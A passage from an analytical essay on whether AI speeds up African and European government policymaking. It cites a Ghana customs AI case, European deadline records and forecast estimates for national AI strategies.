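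The counterargument is that ministries, parliaments and budgets still work at their own pace, and a case from Ghana shows an AI system working faster than the institutions around it. In February 2026 Ghana's tax authority began using an AI system at the port of Tema to check the declared value of imports. According to Priscilla Asantewaa Boateng's analysis in allAfrica, customs revenue rose by half within weeks, from 2.4 to 3.6 billion cedis. But every dispute went to a secretariat in Accra that met only twice a week, so an importer whose goods the system flagged on a Monday waited until Thursday for a hearing. In April freight forwarders went on strike over the lack of a working appeals process.

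European deadlines provide broader evidence for the reply. AI changed enormously between the 2019 deadline for national strategies and the 2025 deadline for naming authorities, but governments were no more punctual in 2025. Although the two tasks differ, the objection implies a large improvement, and there is no sign of one.

Some institutions move quickly. Boateng points to Singapore, which announced a governance framework for AI agents in January 2026, and suggests that African governments may have an advantage because they have fewer old systems to work around. AI can also speed up the paperwork, but South Africa's withdrawn policy shows the risk, since using AI to save time on references delayed the government by many months.

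The objection therefore applies mainly to targets for the use of AI, where forecasters should rely on the last year or two of data and give a wide range. It is much weaker for laws, budgets and new public bodies. It also matters more for some forecasts than others. If AI's progress doubled the pace at which African governments write strategies, to 17% a year, about 39 would have one by the end of 2030, and a majority almost certainly would. Tripling the chance of a UN framework within the year would raise it to only 15%.
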